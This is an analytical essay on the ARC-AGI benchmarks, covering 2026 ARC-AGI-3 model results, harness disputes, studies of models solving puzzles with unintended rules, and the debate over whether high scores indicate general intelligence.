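The first large gains came in July, when GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and, two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before. Opus 5 translated problems into algebra and came up with equations for reflections by itself. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan.

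GPT-6 Astra went further in September. ARC Prize found that it recorded games in a compact shorthand of its own. One plan in its notes, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", refers to changing the lengths of two colored mechanisms. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize was surprised to find that leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game. It had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they could finish the games. Brute-force systems still needed many more actions.

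The score doesn't show how far ahead Astra was. A system gets the maximum score for a level if it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and it earns nothing extra for using half as many. momom2 also objected that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance, and this criticism is correct.

A model can score high on ARC-AGI-2 and still do poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to ARC Prize, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but the games also seem to require abilities that the static puzzles don't, such as keeping track of a long series of moves.

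### Astra with its reasoning turned off

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. Costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| XHigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
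| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort. That was the most expensive of the adapter runs, which suggests that Astra still did a lot of work. It had to write a reply at every turn, and it may have done its working there, since the standard prompt at launch told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. That might also explain why, in the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. At low effort, it could have put some of its thinking into hidden reasoning that the harness then discarded.

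The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning explains only part of the adapter's advantage. With reasoning off, there should have been little to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 61 points. The rest of the gain probably came from compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can keep going without losing what it has learned.

On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning usually made runs cheaper, whereas on the first two versions it generally made them more expensive. A model that thinks longer before each move probably needs fewer moves, which saves money because the model has to process the game's history again every turn. In the standard harness, the run at maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as the one at medium effort.

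Astra used fewer actions than people but cost far more. The best adapter run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they finished.

Action efficiency doesn't measure how much of that computation went into search. A model that has worked out the rules can test thousands of plans internally and then make one move, and the scoring formula counts only the move. ARC Prize could see this happening when it gave Astra a harness with code tools. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. Searching this way is more impressive than pressing keys at random, because the model has to discover the rules first.

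Practice on similar games also isn't counted in the number of actions. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones partly to make such practice less useful, but it can't tell from the action count how much a model practiced.

### Which harness should count

At launch, ARC Prize said the official leaderboard would give every model the same basic prompt and no special harness. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that a good harness's success might come from the intelligence of the person who built it.

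ARC Prize's main evidence came from a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which let a model search its past actions with Python code. On a version of the public game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that a harness developed on a few games might not help with others.

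The first result also showed how much a model could gain from better access to its own history. In April, an agent called TELL, which saves confirmed knowledge in a memory file, had a reported score of 43.9% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's community leaderboard. Three months later, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness.

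That comparison makes Schema look somewhat better than it is. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with Sol at a higher reasoning level and kept the better score. They also tested only public games. But neither seems enough to explain a gain of 82 points.

In July, OpenAI complained about more ordinary settings. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

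Headlines soon compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although the first score came from public games and the second from semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current testing policy. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better.

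The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a dispute about fairness between companies, over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. Chollet responded by accepting general-purpose settings.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both the standard harness and provider adapters. Its official leaderboard, which had previously allowed no harness, now allowed one that wasn't designed for these games.

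The standard harness is better for comparing how well models choose what to write down for later. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It is also closer to how customers use the models. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so its score of 62.7% doesn't establish the limit of its ability to learn the games.

### The 2026 contest

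The offline Kaggle contest allows software built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which the official leaderboard tries to exclude. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model, the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.

ARC Prize described The Duck, Tufa Labs' leading entry at the end of June. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download, and played by writing and running Python. It could view the grid as an image or as text, or zoom in on part of it. It deleted old messages as the conversation grew, so it could keep playing indefinitely. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, while better base models and the ability to see images helped. This was a large change from StochasticGoose, the company's earlier winner, which had relied on trying actions.

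The contest score is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, but the contest entries ran on different hidden games, and their developers could tailor them to the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible entry that scores 100%. Nobody won it in 2026, so the prize carries over to the next contest.

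## Experiments on how models reach correct answers

In the ARC-AGI-3 game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 won a level using a false theory of how the game worked, and the mistake became clear only on the next level. A static puzzle usually has only one test input, so an answer that is right for the wrong reason still counts as correct. To learn how models reach their answers, researchers have asked them to state their rules, changed how puzzles look, and tested the same rule in several ways.

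### Right answers from unintended rules

The most detailed study of this kind is *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, by Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues. They used ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy ARC-style puzzles that each center on one concept, such as "inside and outside". It covers 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests.

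Three reasoning models from 2025 took each test once, giving an output grid and stating the rule in words. They received the puzzles as digits in some runs and as images in others, with or without the ability to run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images. The models' scores below are for medium reasoning effort.

| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
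|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | — | — | 73.0% | — |

When the grids were written as digits, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, and would have scored 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

The team then sorted the stated rules into three kinds. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the examples.

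In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of the input. Claude proposed finding the rarest color codes, sorting them as numbers and returning the second smallest. This fit the examples and gave the right answer, but the codes are arbitrary labels. Both rules give 5 for a row of colors coded 3, 5, 8, but if the row is 3, 8, 5, the intended rule gives 8 and Claude's still gives 5.

Other shortcuts did not involve the codes. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. In another puzzle, only two outputs were plausible, so o3 could get the right one about half the time with a rule other than the intended one.

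In the runs with digits and Python, 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. The team reports about 7% for people, but nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Excluding those raises the human figure to 9%.

The team's percentages also show how often o3 produced the right grid with each kind of rule. The figures below are shares of all 480 tests when o3 could use Python.

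| Rule o3 stated | Digits, right grid | Digits, wrong grid | Images, right grid | Images, wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 55.0% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Unintended | 15.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% | 12.9% |
| Wrong | 4.8% | 8.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.8% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 produced the correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Grading only the grid therefore rejects almost half of the answers based on unintended rules. If correct grids counted only when the stated rule was also the intended one, o3's score would fall from 75.6% to 55%. The human score would fall from 73% to 54% if every unclear rule were treated as unintended, or to about 67% if unclear rules were intended as often as the clear ones, so o3 would probably lose its lead.

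The rule a model states may not be the one it used. The stated rules matched the output grids in more than 90% of the cases the team checked, but a model could have worked out the grid first and then found a rule that fit. The labels also required judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. When the team ran 48 of the tests three times, each model gave the same kind of rule all three times on only a little over half of them.

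The comparison with people is also uneven, because people saw colors and the models saw numbers. People given digits might use numerical shortcuts too. The team acknowledges that nobody has tested this, but argues that a high score on the digit version still doesn't prove that a model reasons with humanlike concepts.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

A model that relies on the order of color codes should do worse if the codes have no order. In a preliminary experiment, the same team replaced the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. It tested GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks of both static versions. The average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

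The team concludes that training on ARC tasks had overfitted GPT-5.2 to the usual digits. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it could have other causes. Grids of punctuation marks are much rarer in text than tables of digits, and a model may also split the punctuation into tokens less regularly. A better test would keep the digits but shuffle which color each one stands for, which would remove the familiar ARC codes without introducing unusual symbols.

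GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score when the usual notation was changed, so most of its success did not depend on that notation. The drop was smaller than the one anokas found by doubling the rows and columns of puzzles, after which o1-mini solved only eight of the 39 puzzles it had solved before.

### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

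When ConceptARC grids were given as digits, most of o3's failures came from choosing a rule other than the intended one. It stated the intended rule in only about a tenth of its wrong answers. o3 also had difficulty writing out large grids. In puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing everything else, it scored 47%, compared with 89% for people. In counting puzzles, where the output is often very small, it scored 80%, compared with 61% for people.

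The models had much more trouble reading the grids when they were given as images. Even with Python, o3 produced the wrong grid in about half the cases where it stated the intended rule. Gemini stated the intended rule in 23.5% of the tests but produced the right grid in only 5.8%. The team found visual errors, such as a misread grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of the o3 answers it could assess and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to measure the picture.

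Wang and colleagues measured how much models improve when each image is first described separately. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% when it described the images first, so better perception was not enough to solve most of the puzzles. The effect was much larger on ACRE, a test in which a model must work out which objects make a board light up. The older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with descriptions from GPT-4o. Its poor vision had therefore hidden a good deal of its reasoning ability on this test.

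These experiments can't directly explain low official scores, because the official tests of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use digits. But a model that reads a grid as one long line of text has a similar problem, since it must work out which cells lie above one another. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* by building a small image model with 18 million parameters and no language training. The model places each grid on a larger canvas, divides the canvas into small patches, and predicts the color of every output cell. It also uses test-time training.

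They added visual features one at a time and measured the score on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Treats the cells as a single line | 26.8% |
| Knows each cell's row and column | 43.0% |
| Also reads patches that can contain several colors | 45.4% |
| Also practices with grids moved around the canvas | 48.3% |
| Also practices with grids resized | 54.5% |

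Giving the network row and column positions added 16 points, more than the other three changes combined. Much of this kind of network's difficulty with ARC-AGI-1 therefore came from how it represented the grid. Combining the model with a second type of image network raised the score to 60.4%, about the average person's score on those tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the combination scored only 11.1%. Better image processing helped far less there, although Hu and colleagues had trained their networks only on ARC-AGI-1 data before the test.

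### Tests of newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), by members of the ConceptARC team, tested whether models from 2026 that solved a puzzle could also use its rule for other purposes. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backward from an output to a possible input.

On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right output for 87.6% of tasks but passed all five extra tests on 37.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the extra tests, passing all five on 58% of tasks. Kimi K2.5, an open model, was 24 percentage points behind Claude on giving the right output but about equal to it on the extra tests. On one task, GPT-5.4 gave the right output but failed all five extra tests.

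Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Without the test that asks for a new pair, the rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. GPT-5.4 seems to have failed on these tasks mainly because it was inconsistent, rather than because it couldn't use a rule in a new way.

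Models also appeared inconsistent when they wrote a correct program but failed another test on the same ARC-AGI-1 task. In 79% of these cases, the wrong answer contradicted the model's own program. The program had the right rule, but the model misapplied it. People make such mistakes too, and since nobody gave people the five tests, it is unclear whether they would do much better.

Beger and colleagues also made 50 new puzzles by hand, and no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them. They estimate that these puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so the low scores don't show how much familiarity helped on the older tasks. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort.

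Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency with more examples of each rule. They wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and tried models that anyone can download on 1,600 of these puzzles, each with ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

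If Qwen's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. A figure anywhere near 24% means that a model has a reliable grasp of some rules. On many other puzzles the models got only some of the ten right, so an official task with one test input would sometimes have given them full credit. A model can also miss some of the ten despite knowing the rule. If it miscopied one grid in ten, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

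Mondorf and colleagues also used generated puzzles to train the vision model that Hu's team designed. It averaged 17.6%, scoring 38.5% on "inside and outside" puzzles but only 0.1% on puzzles about order. Its visual design seems to help much more with spatial relations than with comparing and sorting.

The models' internal representations of puzzles were similar when the puzzles required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, even if their rules and scenes differed. This is evidence that the models don't simply store each puzzle separately. The representations were grouped more by operation than by the concepts people had used to organize the puzzles, which fits the earlier finding that models often solve puzzles in ways the designers didn't intend.

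Replays of ARC-AGI-3 games show a related weakness. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 identifies the mirror effect in the game ar25 but keeps comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* treats such comparisons as a sign that language models interpolate between learned patterns. That explanation is reasonable, though people also start from games they know. By September, ARC Prize was describing how GPT-6 Astra built useful working models of unfamiliar mechanics.

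None of the studies of static puzzles included GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, so their results can't show how often the newest models still use shortcuts.

### What Gemini's color names prove

Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta without being told the benchmark's colors. This was probably not a lucky guess, because color numbering varies. In the standard color codes for computer terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

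This shows that the model had learned the benchmark's format, but not that Google trained it on hidden tasks or did anything unusual. Developers are free to train on the public tasks. OpenAI did so with the o3 preview, and Beger and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card as reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data.

Chollet and colleagues go further and argue that exposure to ARC data helped models solve the hidden tasks, though they can't measure how much. This is plausible, but the color names alone add little support for it. Their account includes no comment from Google.

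The symbol experiment comes closer to measuring an effect, since it changed GPT-5.2's score by 14 points on one version and 8 on the other. But it can only measure the benefit of familiar notation, because a model that had practiced on thousands of similar rules might still recognize them in symbols.

### How hidden tasks can become familiar

Developers can't train on the exact tasks in a private test set, but they can train on close imitations of the public ones. If a model trains on enough puzzles that it generated itself, as *ARC-AGI-3* describes, those puzzles may cover the range of possible tasks so densely that most hidden tasks closely resemble one of them.

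The number of random practice puzzles needed to cover most of the possible rules depends on how long the rules are. If every hidden rule applies three operations in order, chosen from a library of 100, there are a million possible rules, and five million puzzles would include more than 99% of them. With five operations, there are ten billion possible rules, and the same number of puzzles would include only about 0.05%. But a model may not need to have seen the exact combination. In the *Compositional-ARC* experiment, a small network got 78% right on combinations missing from its training data.

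Mondorf and colleagues' generator builds puzzles from a small set of parts: a scene, a way of selecting objects, and an action to perform on them. It can express every puzzle in the original ConceptARC, even though people designed those by hand.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks are harder to imitate. Nguyen and Trinh list features of real tasks that their generator can't produce, including colors with their own meaning and outputs larger than the input. Their generator can add a key that assigns roles to colors, but the key is always a ten-cell strip at the border with the same six roles. A model can learn to read that strip once, but keys in ARC-AGI-2 tasks take a new form each time. This may partly explain why adding nearly 96,000 generated tasks did not improve the score of NVARC's model.

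Quality control also limits the method. Re-ARC has a separate checking program for each of its tasks, while NVARC relied on running code that a language model had written. Code that runs can still produce examples that fit several rules. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed their generated puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

Hu and colleagues' vision model is direct evidence that practice can raise scores on unseen tasks. It scored 26.4% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 when it trained only on the examples in each test puzzle, and 54.5% when it first practiced on the benchmark's training tasks and about 400,000 Re-ARC examples. A large language model might gain less because it starts with far more general knowledge.

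## Does a high score show general intelligence?

A perfect score might show only that a model is very good at colored-grid puzzles, even if it had never practiced on similar ones and solved each by the intended rule. Whether the score shows more than that depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates low validity with a researcher who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day. The researcher gets an exact number but understands happiness less well than before. The post argues that a bad measure of intelligence is likewise worse than having no measure.

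Psychologists use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a test is valid. Applied to ARC-AGI, each could establish something different.

| Kind of evidence | What to check | What it could establish about generality |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks cover the full range of the ability | How far beyond grid puzzles the score might apply |
| Process | How solvers reach their answers | Whether they use the ability or a shortcut |
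| Agreement | Whether models that do well here also do well on other tests | Whether the score reflects an ability that many tasks share |
| Prediction | Whether the score forecasts success on later, unfamiliar tasks | Whether the ability carries over to new problems |

The ConceptARC experiments are evidence about process. Most of the public argument has been about content.

### What passing and failing would mean

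ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard. On this view, a low score shows that a system lacks something people have, but a gap may remain after a high score, even though that benchmark can no longer detect it.

A commenter in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, another Effective Altruism Forum discussion, put the point more strongly, saying that a system must solve ARC-AGI-2 to be AGI but that solving it isn't sufficient.

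This rule needs a pass mark, because the average person solves only about 60% of the semi-private tasks. The reasoning models that scored 3% in early 2025 clearly lacked some ability that people have, but a model that scored 55% would have been close to an ordinary person. The harness can also cause a low score, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

If failing the test is evidence against general intelligence, passing must be at least some evidence for it. Assuming any generally intelligent system would pass, the strength of that evidence depends on how often systems that aren't generally intelligent also pass.

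| Chance that a system without general intelligence passes | Probability of general intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |

A high score on ARC-AGI is strong evidence of general intelligence only if systems without general intelligence rarely achieve one. Practice on similar puzzles makes a high score more likely for such systems, so it weakens the evidence even if the rules allow it.

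*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* treats the evidence unevenly. It says even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system is AGI, but it also points out that a chart of GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly a flat line. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%. Anyone who took the flat line as evidence of slow progress should also give the later rise some weight.

### Are grid puzzles too narrow?

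Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* that the puzzles are a very specific kind of problem, which a system can solve by trying many combinations of known operations and checking the results against the examples. Most real-world problems don't allow this. A surgeon, for example, can't test many procedures on a patient before choosing one.

The description of massive trial and error fits the o3 preview's expensive run better than it fits later, far cheaper models. But the objection that the tasks are narrow applies to the newer models too, because it doesn't depend on cost.

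In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that reasoning systems could reliably automate a domain if their pretraining data covered it well and the task gave feedback they could verify. The first two versions of ARC-AGI now come close to meeting both conditions, because published puzzles provide the coverage and the example pairs let a solver check its rule. A system could therefore score very high even if it worked well only in such domains. The team concluded that these systems had "non-zero fluid intelligence" but that their reasoning still depended more on what they knew than people's does.

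In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) expects recent models to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended work. He was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, which he had long argued AI systems should do, but he said the key question was how robust that ability is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the model works.

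A defender of the benchmark can reply that every practical test is narrow. Vahdati and colleagues say that ARC-AGI draws on tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete a visual pattern. These patterns are no closer to ordinary life than ARC-AGI's colored grids, but psychologists use them to measure general reasoning because people who do well on them tend to do well on many other reasoning tests.

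But psychologists found that correlation in people, and Chollet's argument that skill at chess is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person applies equally to his own puzzles. A narrow test could still be a good measure of general ability in machines, but someone has to show that machines' scores on it correlate with their success at other tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 covers more than the static puzzles do, since a player has to explore and infer the goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark's scope is still tightly bounded. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite way to win. A new employee, by comparison, may have to work out which of several conflicting goals matters to the boss.

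### Do new versions move the goalposts?

The case for calling the latest systems generally intelligent rests on more than a single high score. The foundation built each new version after seeing what AI systems could and couldn't do, yet the systems passed 84% sooner each time, taking about five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than a year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI said on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The Hacker News commenter intenex argued that a system is effectively AGI if it passes the best-known test of progress toward AGI after that test has been made harder several times, and asked doubters what would still need to be achieved. The question is fair, because if a harder test follows every success and critics never say what would satisfy them, no result can count in favor of AGI.

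ARC Prize can reply that it never promised to declare AGI when a version was solved. It says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Another commenter in the same discussion similarly described the series as a way to find things that people do well and AI does badly, so that AI teams can work on them. On that description, each success is supposed to be followed by a new version.

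The foundation and its founders have sometimes claimed more for the benchmark. Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that it enabled "fair general intelligence comparisons" between people and AI systems, and the 2024 prize announcement said a solution was on the critical path to AGI. Neither statement makes a high score sufficient for AGI, so the standard hasn't changed. But a test that allows fair comparisons should also be informative when the AI system outperforms people, and the foundation now puts less emphasis on what such a result would show.

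People on both sides often don't say what would count as AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined statements by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. Brockman said of Astra and AGI, "I do think we're there", and Huang said that AGI had arrived. Neither statement included a definition or a test. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, concludes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

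Some people who define AGI set the bar much lower than ARC Prize does. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* cites the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that the first of four stages of AGI has begun. Forrester defines a system at that stage as one that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could meet that standard without being able to learn most human skills.

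OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used different standards. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion quoted him describing AGI as the equivalent of a median human whom a company could hire as a remote co-worker. They also quoted a 2023 interview in which he said he wouldn't call the mission "done" if an AI couldn't discover new physics, which most remote workers couldn't do either.

People also disagree about whether the model or the whole system should get the credit. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. The distinction matters when comparing models, and TNW corrected its earlier comparison of that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. It matters less for judging general intelligence, because intenex is right that a generally intelligent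 combination of model and software would still be generally intelligent. But ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted in the same article, didn't think either score settled the matter, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

### Can anyone test Chollet's criterion?

In December 2024, Chollet proposed a standard that doesn't depend on any one benchmark. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues said that AI had not yet met this standard. ARC-AGI-3, released two months later, supported their claim, as the best model scored 0.5%. But people finished its games in only 42% of attempts, so the games were not clearly easy for regular people.

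The criterion addresses the complaint about moving goalposts, because the goal stays the same while the tasks change. It is much easier to show that the criterion has not been met than to show that it has. One new kind of task that people find easy and AI systems find hard shows that AGI has not arrived. If designers try to invent such a task and fail, the task may not exist, or they may not have thought of it yet.

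A practical version would need a limit on the search. Suppose independent designers invent 100 kinds of task that most people can do on their first try, and test an existing model on all of them. If the model does at least as well as people on every one, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such designs would reveal a gap. (If the true share were 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%.) But this holds only for the kinds of task these designers tend to invent, so it wouldn't cover a weakness that nobody had thought to look for.

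The designers would also have to agree on several definitions in advance:

- how many people must succeed before a task counts as easy
- whether the AI system may use a harness, and how much it may spend
- whether physical tasks such as folding clothes count

The last choice could decide the outcome, since a language model without a body can't fold a shirt.

Chollet's criterion may also be too strict. A system that could do everything people can except one odd kind of visual puzzle would not count as AGI under this criterion, though most people would probably call it generally intelligent. AGI Society describes a less demanding test of ten very different tasks, proposed by Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Their test has a clear pass mark, but developers can prepare for the tasks because they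 are public.

### Chollet's forecast and the next benchmark

After Astra's release, Chollet wrote that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he had told people a frontier model would take about a year to saturate it, depending on how much companies explicitly targeted it. It took six months, so he concluded that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated. A commenter copied his post into the Hacker News discussion.

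Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet had also brought forward his AGI forecast, but gave no new date. The post quoted on Hacker News is about the benchmark and the speed of progress, and doesn't mention a date for AGI either.

Another commenter quoted a February post in which Chollet predicted that scores would rise quickly if big labs targeted the new benchmark, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. The early result could therefore mean either that models became generally more capable faster than he expected or that companies worked harder on this benchmark than he expected. Only the first would be a good reason to expect AGI sooner.

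ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, and open-ended innovation. Such tests would address the criticism that its games are closed-ended. But they don't fit well with the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI", because ordinary people don't design better AI systems and few come up with important inventions. A model that failed such a test might lack something that the best researchers have, but the failure wouldn't show that it was less general than an ordinary person. A test of innovation would also be harder to score, since nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

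### Comparison with other tests and practical work

If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability, a model that improves greatly on it should also improve on most other demanding tests. GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of this because it scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. The figures below come from the foundation, the research group Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis.

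| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 60% | 69% |
| GDP.pdf (reasoning over professional documents) | 27% | 31% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72% | 68% |

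Most of the scores rose, which is some evidence that Astra's gain wasn't limited to games. The sizes of the gains can't be compared directly because the tests differ in scale and difficulty. Astra's advantage was also uneven. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

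Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports mixed results for longer office work. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, Astra would be expected to win about 63% of comparisons with Sol on the first test and 44% on the second.

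Astra used 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol. Its rating may have been lower because it stopped too early or checked its work less. ARC-AGI-3 rewards a model for taking few actions, whereas someone paying for a report might prefer a model that took longer and made fewer mistakes. Taking fewer steps could therefore raise a model's ARC-AGI-3 score but lower its GDPval rating, even if its underlying ability was the same.

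The choice of tests can also change how models compare overall. TNW reported that Astra and Sol both first scored 61 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, and Astra led by six points. The older tasks may have been too easy to separate the two models.

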